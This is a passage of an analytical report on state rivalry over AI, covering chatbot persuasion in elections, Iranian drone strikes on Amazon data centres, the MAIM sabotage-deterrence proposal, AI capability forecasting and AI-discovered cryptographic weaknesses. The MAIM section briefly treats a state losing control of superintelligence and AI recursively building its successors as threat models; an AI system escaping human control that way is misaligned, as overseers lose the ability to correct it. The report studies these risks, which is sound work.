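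### From an experiment to an election

In the 2026 study, researchers questioned participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. An effect that lasts months is still notable after one chat of about 14 minutes, but a campaign would probably need to reach people repeatedly or shortly before they voted.

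A 10-point shift on an agreement scale also does not mean that 10 per cent of people change their vote. Participants discussed policies, not candidates they might have supported for years. They had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas most voters can ignore a stranger who wants to argue about politics. In a real campaign, the other side would also try to persuade voters.

The Romanian result shows how these limits might affect an election. About 9.24 million people cast valid votes in the first round. If a chatbot had held long conversations with 1% of them and 5% of that group had changed their vote, about 4,600 votes would have changed. That is far too few to put Georgescu in the runoff, but enough to decide whether he faced Lasconi or Ciolacu.

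Holding 92,000 such conversations through false accounts would be difficult, since most of the operations Anthropic found could barely get anyone to read their posts. A company that already runs a popular chatbot would not have this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build and control persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for. A government with power over such a company could use its chatbot to reach another country's voters without creating false accounts.

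## Attacks on data centres and the proposal to deter by sabotage

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. A year earlier, three American authors had argued that the threat of sabotage, including strikes on data centres, could stop rival states from racing to superintelligence. The attacks show how badly a few drones can damage a data centre, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the threat of such damage would hold back an AI project.

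### The strikes and the outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, at first said only that "objects" had hit a site in the UAE and started a fire, as 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported. The next day it confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites there and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places.

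Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the AWS data centre in Bahrain because the American military used it, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the strikes may have been the first to target data centres in a war, and that Iran threatened others in the region.

About 60 AWS services failed. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported problems with its platforms and mobile app, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that some people in the UAE could not pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balance. Government bodies also relied on the damaged services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres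 in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

| When in 2026 | What happened | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones damaged three sites. | Amazon confirmed it. |
| April | A second group of data centres in Bahrain failed, which took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. | Markovic reported it. |
| July | Cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. | Iran claimed it. |
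| September | Amazon said it could not recover some customers' data. | Amazon announced it. |

The April and September entries come from *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), and the July claim comes from *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026). Markovic does not mention a July strike when describing the damage, so the Iranian claim calls for some caution.

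### Why the backups failed

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate buildings and power supplies. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should lose nothing if one burns down. If, for example, each of three zones had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in a given month for unrelated reasons, the chance of all three failing in the same month would be one in a million. But an enemy who can hit one zone can probably hit the others, so failures in a war are not independent.

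Amazon said that the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what the region was designed to withstand. It lost all the data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then, some using backups. Amazon promised news about restoring its UAE services "in the coming months" and another update on Bahrain in early 2027, so full recovery will take most of a year at best.

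A copy in another country would have survived. Some governments make it harder to keep copies abroad by requiring banks to store customer records within the country. This protects the records from foreign courts and spies but leaves them within range of the same drones.

The attacks also hurt the Gulf's plans to sell computing power to the world. In May 2025 Trump attended the unveiling of a data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi that would need 5 gigawatts of electricity, more than two Hoover Dams can produce. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026 and that the deal appeared stalled. OpenAI did not comment, and it may have had other reasons to wait. Still, companies deciding where to spend tens of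 billions of dollars on data centres now have to consider the risk that they will be bombed.

### Why AI makes data centres targets

Data centres were important before the recent growth of AI, but AI has made some of them larger and more valuable targets. The chips that train a frontier model must exchange data constantly, so developers usually put them close together, and a single cut in power or cooling could stop them all.

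A large data centre is also hard to hide. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, observes that the cloud consists of buildings with addresses, and that drones can reach them. Data centres are difficult to bury because of their size and the heat they give off.

As armed forces use more AI, they give enemies a military reason to attack commercial data centres. The American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, though it has not said whether the strikes affected its work. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action. The attacker must still weigh the likely harm to civilians, which is difficult when a data centre serves both armed forces and civilian customers such as banks.

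Drones also give the attacker a cost advantage. An Iranian Shahed drone is commonly estimated to cost $20,000 to $50,000, while an American Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. By Jervis's dollar-for-dollar test, using a Patriot to shoot down a Shahed greatly favours the attacker. Guns and cheaper interceptors can narrow the gap, but someone has to install them at every site worth protecting.

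### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals' ability to damage each other's AI projects could keep the peace. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to dominate every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the AI, it could endanger everyone.
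2. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would sabotage it. They would start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and strike data centres only as a last resort.
4. Each state would expect this response and therefore would not try to gain sole control.

MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) conclude in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM therefore does not depend on identifying a saboteur or on weapons that survive a first strike. A developer who expects sabotage has reason to hesitate even if nobody would ever learn who did it.

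The proposal's main red line, or trigger for sabotage, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. To make accidents less likely, the proposal calls for states to discuss their red lines, agree on an order of increasingly severe responses and allow some inspection. It also calls for them to put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that only a missile could stop them.

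In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates two claims that the original paper makes together: a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they should. Someone could accept the prediction and still want to prevent it from coming true. The prediction depends on whether rivals can see a dangerous project, can stop it, and can do so without starting a larger war.

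### Whether rivals could see the project

Satellites can find a large data centre, but how its chips are used matters more than where it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can contribute as much as more hardware. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials for roughly this reason. A government might also mistake a rival's stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the rival only wants to expand its cloud services.

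Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms, because real bids for dominance would be rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one large AI project in 20 is such a bid, and that spies identify 90 per cent of the real bids but also flag 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Of every 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of the warnings would be wrong.

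MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI already helps with AI research and will do more of it as models improve, so a state could approach the proposed red line of full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Once it crossed the line, its rivals might have little time left to respond. Threatening sabotage to obtain inspections does not fully solve this, because a state that makes the threat must already be able to tell when to carry it out.

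Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid. The example is suggestive, but a change in who writes a company's research code is much less visible to outsiders than a blackout.

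In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that there will be a single moment to watch for. He expects AI to advance unevenly across fields and many of its benefits to take years to appear. If he is right, neither side will get a sudden chance to dominate, so MAIM would lose both its trigger and much of its rationale.

The Gulf strikes provide little evidence on whether a state could detect that a rival was automating AI research, because Iran did not need to find that out. It knew where Amazon's buildings were, and it said it knew that the American military used one of them. Nothing public suggests that anyone there was automating AI research.

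### Whether sabotage would stop it

Critics at the American research organisation RAND doubt that either country could stop the other's AI projects by force. Mazarr argued with two colleagues, and again in his later essay, that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks might achieve even less, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good copy after an interruption. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

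*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sabotage of nuclear programmes as a precedent, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's and Allied raids on Nazi Germany's. These attacks had mixed results. North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Iran's programme survived the Stuxnet cyberattack, and Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025. Germany never built a bomb, though the raids were only one reason.

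To stop a recursion, a cyberattack would need to be fast, intense and controlled all at once, which is unlikely under Maschmeyer's trilemma. Attackers could spend years preparing, as Volt Typhoon has done in American utilities, but the data centre's owner might find the intruders and remove them just before the attack was needed.

Hendrycks and Khoja fairly reply that AI projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to conceal, that their security is weak, and that a powerful state could block their supply of chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but doing so would take time and money away from research. On this view, sabotage is useful even if it only causes delay.

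The strikes on Amazon support the proposal on one point, since damage to three sites disrupted the region for more than six months. But most customers carried on from data centres elsewhere, and an American AI developer could move its work in the same way if it had spare chips. Bahrain is also only a few hundred kilometres from Iran, while China would have to hit targets across the Pacific, beyond the range of cheap drones launched from its own territory.

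### How certain the sabotage must be

Sabotage might delay a project without deterring a state from starting it. Let *W* be the value of winning, *F* the cost of a project that sabotage destroys, and *s* the probability that sabotage succeeds. If holding back is worth zero, going ahead is worth (1 − *s*)*W* − *sF* on average. A state therefore holds back only if *s* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *F*).

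If a state gains 100 by winning and loses 25 by failing, the threat of sabotage deters it only if the sabotage is more than 80 per cent likely to succeed. If winning is worth 400, the figure rises to about 94 per cent. This is a difficulty for MAIM, because the more power superintelligence would bring, the more reason rivals have to attack, but the more certain their attack must be to succeed before it deters anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the essay Mazarr was repeating, also argues that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it destroyed, so it may as well try.

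The sum leaves out two things that favour deterrence. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence will value building it first less highly. Open attacks could also lead to a war, which would cost far more than the project. The risk of war strengthens the threat but also makes it more dangerous to carry out.

### Whether the attacks would escalate

A state that sabotages a rival's AI has to expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a nuclear response. If so, the United States could deter China from carrying out the sabotage that was meant to restrain American AI development.

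Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM rewards attacking first. Nuclear deterrence stayed fairly stable because each side could retaliate after any attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. He and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches the other's projects for signs of danger and may misread them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make matters worse, because once covert sabotage stopped working, the only threat left would be missiles.

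Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that a government that feared for its survival might attack even without a written doctrine, and that an agreed order of responses would at least give both sides a chance to stop early. They are probably right that the temptation already exists. But a doctrine can also make an attack seem normal, and the victim of a small act of sabotage meant as a warning may see it as the start of a larger attack.

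The Gulf strikes cannot settle this argument. Iran was retaliating against a country that was already bombing it, so the strikes do not show how a state at peace would respond to an attack on its data centres. Iran was also not trying to stop an AI project, it has no nuclear weapons, and the Amazon buildings were not on American soil.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 per cent likely that the United States would then back down. The probability that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

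Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks, causes a long delay and the United States does not back down. That makes a dangerous confrontation about two-thirds as likely as the outcome MAIM's supporters want. His inputs are personal judgements, but anyone who finds MAIM plausible should also estimate the risk of such a confrontation.

### Protecting data centres instead

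Other strategists propose making AI harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI projects, and that each spread out and protect its own data centres and prepare its society to cope with disruption. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to focus on surviving the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first. Protection has the advantage that it works without the rival's consent, since a promise not to attack would be hard to trust.

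This advice conflicts directly with MAIM, under which states should leave their most advanced projects open to sabotage. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to that while its policy is to win the race, as does Beijing while it has far fewer chips to lose. Protection also carries a risk, because a rival may see a heavily defended project as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Supporters and critics of MAIM can agree on protecting the data centres that run banks and hospitals. MAIM requires only the largest AI projects to be vulnerable, so its supporters can also favour copying customer records abroad and keeping essential services in separate buildings from military computing. This separation would give an attacker less excuse for cutting off a bank in order to hit an army, but it would not protect the bank from an enemy that was targeting the bank itself.

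## What the cases share and why disruption is hard to foresee

The nine cases show how states compete over AI and disrupt one another. They differ in how much AI mattered, how much warning people had and how sure anyone can be about who was responsible.

| Case | Surface | Means | Role of AI | Warning beforehand | Harm done | Certainty about who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American race policy | Armed forces and firms that adopt AI quickly | Orders, contracts and light regulation | The prize | A published plan | No known disruption, but more to attack | Complete |
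| American chip controls | Supply of chips | Export licenses | The target | Published rules, often changed | Probably slower training of China's best models | Complete |
| Chinese rare-earth controls | Supply of magnets | Export licenses | Slight | A halt in shipments to Japan in 2010 | Car plants stopped for days or weeks | Complete, though delays are deniable |
| Volt Typhoon | Power, water, telecoms and transport | Stolen passwords | None known | Public advisories since 2023 | No known outage | Strong evidence against China, which denies it |
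| Russian cyberattacks | Power, phones and business software | Destructive programs | Some code in 2025 | Many warnings, often of the wrong thing | Outages of hours or days, and perhaps $10 billion from NotPetya | Strong for most attacks |
| AI-run spying | Government and company networks | AI agents | Most of the hands-on work | Tests of AI hacking | Stolen data | Companies blame groups linked to China |
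| Food refrigeration | Shops and cold stores | Changed settings | Possible but unproven | Reports of exposed controllers since 2019 | Spoiled food and at least 15 fires | Iran likely for October, less clear for November |
| Romanian election | Voters and courts | Paid influencers and coordinated accounts | Little evidence | General warnings about Russia | An annulled election | Coordination clear, Russian direction unproven |
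| Gulf data centres | Cloud services | Drones | One reason the sites mattered | Bombing of Iran the day before | Months of disruption and lost data | High |

### Common features and real differences

In most of these cases, the attacker's actions looked routine. The drones in the Gulf are the obvious exception. Chinese officials processed license applications slowly, Volt Typhoon logged in with real passwords, and the refrigeration hackers changed settings that technicians routinely change. NotPetya arrived in a regular update to a tax program. Security staff look for unusual activity, so they struggle to detect an opponent who does nothing unusual until the end.

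The victims were mostly private owners who had saved a little money by accepting a risk. Car makers held only a few weeks' stock of magnets because storing more is expensive. Shops kept the factory password because nobody was responsible for changing it. Each decision was reasonable for the owner during the years when nothing went wrong.

How long the harm lasted depended mainly on whether the victim had a substitute. Ukrainian engineers could close switches by hand, and the French blood service could move its plasma to another cold room. Amazon's customers had no substitute if the only copy of their data was in Bahrain.

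The clearest difference between the cases is how openly governments acted. They publish their export controls, whereas a state that hacks a utility gains from denying it. The cases also differ in how much they relied on AI. AI did most of the labour in the two spying campaigns, but NotPetya, the costliest attack in the table, was carried out without it in 2017. States have had only a year or two to try AI-assisted sabotage, so past cases are a poor guide to how much damage it could do.

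The table also includes only what people discovered. Outsiders learned of Vapor Panda's methods because the group made a mistake, and staff at the smaller Polish heating plant at first mistook the attack for a maintenance fault. Known attackers are probably clumsier than average. Attacks that defenders stopped early are missing too, so it is hard to say which way the whole record is biased.

### Access that nobody has found

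A forecaster estimating the likelihood of a blackout would start by asking how many utilities an enemy can already enter. Pre-positioning, or gaining access before an attack, works only if that number stays secret, and defenders can count only the intrusions they detect.

They can estimate the rest the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search the same utilities separately. One finds 40 intrusions, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent, so it probably finds about 30 per cent of all intrusions. If its 30 finds are about 30 per cent of the total, there are about 100 intrusions. The two teams have found 58 between them, which leaves about 42 undetected.

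The method works only if the teams' chances of finding an intrusion are unrelated. But an intruder who logs in with a valid password, stays for four hours and deletes the records is hard for either team to find, so both teams will catch the same careless intruders and miss the same careful ones. The true total will therefore be higher than 100, and the estimate will be least reliable for the careful intruders, who matter most.

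Even a complete count would not reveal what the intruders planned to do or whether their access would still work on the day.

### Choices that leaders have not made yet

Sabotage between states is harder for insurers to forecast than storms because it usually depends on a decision by a few people. They may not decide until a crisis arrives, and their decision may surprise their own officials. If the guests invited to the signing of Trump's AI order in May 2026 could not foresee that he would postpone it, a foreign intelligence service had little chance of foreseeing it.

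The probability of an attack can also change quickly. In an invented example, there is a 5 per cent chance in any year of a serious crisis over Taiwan. If one occurs, there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing orders attacks on American utilities, and a 50 per cent chance that they work. The yearly probability of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.75 per cent. Once a crisis begins, and before any intruder has acted, that probability rises to 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, which is twenty times as high.

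Spies can sometimes learn what a leader intends. American agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022, partly because an army on a border is hard to hide. Hackers give no such sign when they prepare, and many experts who correctly expected the invasion were wrong about the cyberattacks that came with it.

### Many firms with one supplier

Shared suppliers make disruption hard to foresee because they can replace frequent small failures with rare large ones. If 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year, and their failures are independent, about ten fail each year. If the firms instead fail only when a supplier they all depend on fails, and that supplier has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, the average is still ten failures a year. But in most years no firm fails, and about once a century all 1,000 fail together.

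| | Independent failures | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| What a typical year looks like | Between 4 and 16 firms fail | No firm fails |
| Chance that every firm fails in a given year | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance of 20 years without any failure | Practically zero | 82% |

The last figure is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times. A manager who has used the supplier for two decades without trouble will probably think it safe, but that record would be the usual outcome even if the danger were real. If the yearly risk were 5 per cent, there would still be a 36 per cent chance of 20 quiet years. The record is therefore only a little more than twice as likely at a 1 per cent risk as at a 5 per cent risk, so it barely helps the manager tell a safe supplier from a bad one.

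With independent firms, by contrast, one year provides 1,000 observations. Ten failures would be good evidence that the risk was around 1 per cent, and 50 would show that something had changed.

Firms can still be right to use large suppliers, because a specialist may run a system much better than 1,000 small firms could. If the specialist's yearly risk of failure were 0.2 per cent, the average number of failures a year would fall from ten to two, and each customer would be better off. But there would still be a 0.2 per cent chance each year that all the customers would fail together. No customer has much reason to pay to reduce that chance, because the loss from a joint failure falls largely on other people. The same reasoning applies to a model of freezer controller that hundreds of shops use, or to the Taiwanese factories that make most of the world's best AI chips.

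A real supplier's failure seldom takes down every customer, because some will be running an older version or will have switched their machines off for the night. The example therefore overstates the size of a typical joint failure, but it correctly shows that years without one prove little about the risk.

### Both sides learn

Forecasts based on past attacks go out of date because attackers and defenders both study those attacks. The 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid was more ambitious than the 2015 one, but engineers restored power much faster, so a forecast based on the first blackout would have overestimated how long the second would last.

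Attackers improve too. After the FBI disrupted Volt Typhoon's network, the group replaced it with one that was harder to shut down. Iran's Shahid Kaveh went from attacking one manufacturer's devices to attacking several manufacturers'.

Publishing a warning can help attackers as well as defenders. News of the October attack on French freezers led many owners to take their controllers off the internet, but anyone interested also learned from it that the method worked.

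Good warnings also tend to look wrong afterwards. If a utility is warned that it is a target, then finds and removes the intruder, nothing happens and the warning looks like a false alarm. If Ukraine had been less prepared for the attack on its grid in April 2022, the gloomy forecasts of the previous winter would now seem more accurate.

### AI abilities that outrun forecasts

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models had time horizons of about an hour. By November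 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the figure by about ten in a year. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was closer to seven months. An official who used that older rate to plan two years ahead would have expected an elevenfold increase, while the new rate gives a hundredfold one. Errors in a growth rate compound over time, which matters to utilities because they buy equipment meant to last for decades.

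AI researchers have trouble with this too. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be under 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. Neither forecast can fairly be judged against the November figure of 27 hours, which is closer to her first, because the two sets of tasks are different. The uncertainty was large in any case, with METR's range for Opus 4.6 running from 5.3 to 66 hours.

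Critics have found several problems with the measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the times humans took. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the task lengths could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so the speed of progress is better established than the level it has reached.

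AI may also perform much worse at work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google recorded internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR found a similar weakness in tasks that need judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

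This gap is less reassuring for defenders than it might seem. Models are easiest to train on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much of hacking is like that, since a password either works or it doesn't. Choosing a target and deciding whether a blackout would serve a political purpose require judgement, and in the spying campaigns people made those decisions themselves.

Outsiders also see the newest models late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings as showing that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's range ran from 1.3 to three times, and it attributed most, but not all, of the change to AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D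 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The company wanted to avoid helping its competitors. As a result, governments and banks have to plan for abilities they can't examine.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. Cryptography protects nearly everything on the internet. It keeps card payments and messages private and lets a computer check that an update comes from the company that claims to have sent it.

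Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies have not disclosed their methods, the affected systems or the exact dates of the discoveries. They do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public.

The discoveries changed official plans at once. In June, Trump had signed an order giving federal agencies until 2035 to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA now wanted the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half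 of 2027. The urgency surprised the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who pointed out in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the replacement methods are all relatively new, so cryptographers have had less time to try to break them.

A scan of the internet can find a freezer controller that still has its factory password, but it could not have revealed this danger in advance, because a system that relies on flawed mathematics appears secure until someone finds the flaw. It is also impossible to know who else has found it. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and a rival state that made the same discovery would have good reason to keep it secret.

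Messages already sent are at risk too, because the NSA believes that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. Suppose a ministry needs four years to change its systems and its messages must stay secret for ten. The old encryption then has to hold for 14 years from today to protect a message sent just before the change. The ministry has to act now unless it is confident that nobody will break that encryption before then, and few people could be confident of that after this December.

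The affair was only partly a failure of foresight. The United States had published post-quantum standards in 2024 because it feared quantum computers, so a replacement was ready when a different danger appeared. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, remains confident in those standards but said that earlier projections urgently need re-evaluating given what AI can now do.

The replacement could create a new version of the shared-supplier problem. If every bank and ministry moves to structured lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards, one discovery could expose them all. On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on these lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of outside cryptographers, found the attack impractical. Even 2 to the power of 1,000 operations on a quantum computer would be far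 too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. But the panel expects the attack to improve. It recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and wants standards bodies to approve a wider range of them, even if some are slower.

### What the loss models assume

Insurers invent catastrophes and work out the consequences so that they can estimate the losses before a real one happens. In 2015 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario in which hackers physically damage 50 of the nearly 700 generators in the north-eastern United States. The damage sets off a wider blackout that leaves 93 million people without power and costs the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version.

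Most of that result follows from the assumption about the generators. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid damaged no generator, and the part of the 2016 attack that might have caused lasting damage failed. Lloyd's called its scenario "severe, yet plausible", which is fair if the reader remembers that it starts after the hackers have succeeded at the hardest part.

In a later scenario about payments, an unprecedented, sophisticated attack hits several financial organisations at once, according to CIR Magazine's *Lloyd’s tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack*. Lloyd’s put the average cost to the world economy at $3.5 trillion over five years, based on three levels of severity with costs ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

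Lloyd's gives the mildest version of the scenario a 3.32 per cent chance of occurring in the next five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. These figures are inconsistent, because an event that happens once in 30 years on average has about a 16 per cent chance of happening in five, while a 3.32 per cent chance over five years means about once in 150 years. The expected loss of $140 billion is 4 per cent of $3.5 trillion, so the calculation seems to treat 4 per cent as the five-year chance of any of the three versions. If 4 per cent were the yearly chance instead, the expected loss over five years would be nearly five times as large. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* adds that British government research also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

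In a 2020 paper, Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used records of actual payments to examine what would happen if hackers stopped one large American bank from sending money for a day, while it could still receive it. Other banks would keep paying it and get nothing back, until some ran short of money themselves. If the hacked bank were one of the five most active, the disruption would affect 38 per cent of the network on average.

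In that basic version the other banks carry on as normal. If they hold back payments out of caution, the value of missed payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily output. The two results differ only because of how frightened people behave, which records of normal payments cannot show. Central banks can also step in. In 1985 the Federal Reserve lent the Bank of New York more than $20 billion overnight after a software fault left the bank unable to deliver government bonds.

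### Checking the models against accidents

Accidents are the best available test of these models because a broken system stops working whether the cause was sabotage or a mistake. In August 2003, a software fault and overgrown trees helped cause a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most had power again within two days. Official estimates put the American cost at between $4 billion and $10 billion. The least expensive version of the Lloyd's blackout scenario costs at least 24 times as much for about twice as many people. That is possible only if the power stays off much longer, which again depends on the hackers wrecking generators rather than just tripping them.

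The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 shows how much damage a shared supplier can cause in about an hour. The company sent out a faulty update to its security software, and Windows computers that installed it crashed and would not restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, many of which needed manual repair. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud failures, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

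Microsoft calculated that fewer than 1 per cent of Windows computers had crashed. The damage was large because the customers were airlines, banks and hospitals, whose importance is why they buy good security software. The accident was also fairly mild, since files were intact once a machine restarted. NotPetya, which erased data, probably hit far fewer computers but may have cost more.

Loss estimates in the trillions look high compared with these figures. The 2003 blackout and the CrowdStrike failure each cost less than a hundredth of the lowest payments scenario. But an enemy, unlike an accident, can choose when to strike and can strike again during repairs. Accidents are therefore a poor guide to how bad a deliberate attack could get, though they show reasonably well how a failure spreads.

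A series of failures in November 2026 led many people to suspect an attack. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the dates and explanations.

| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and office software worldwide | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer |
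| 13 November | American air traffic, for more than four hours | A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's app and music stores | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the NSA | Trouble during maintenance |

The government found no sign that the failures were connected or that anyone had attacked the systems. But a cyberattack did hit an unclassified CIA system around the same time, which probably added to people's worry. JPMorgan's trouble is the closest thing to a test of the New York Fed's model. It delayed customers' transfers and unsettled the financial system until the bank fixed it, but the bank did not lose the ability to send payments for a whole day, so the model's more alarming results remain untested.

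AI contributed indirectly to at least one of the failures. It had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards and that this had happened at the NSA. Organisations have to choose between staying exposed to attackers while they test a fix and risking an outage by rushing to install it. As AI finds more flaws, both risks will grow, and outsiders will find it harder to tell sabotage from failed maintenance.

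### The record of warnings

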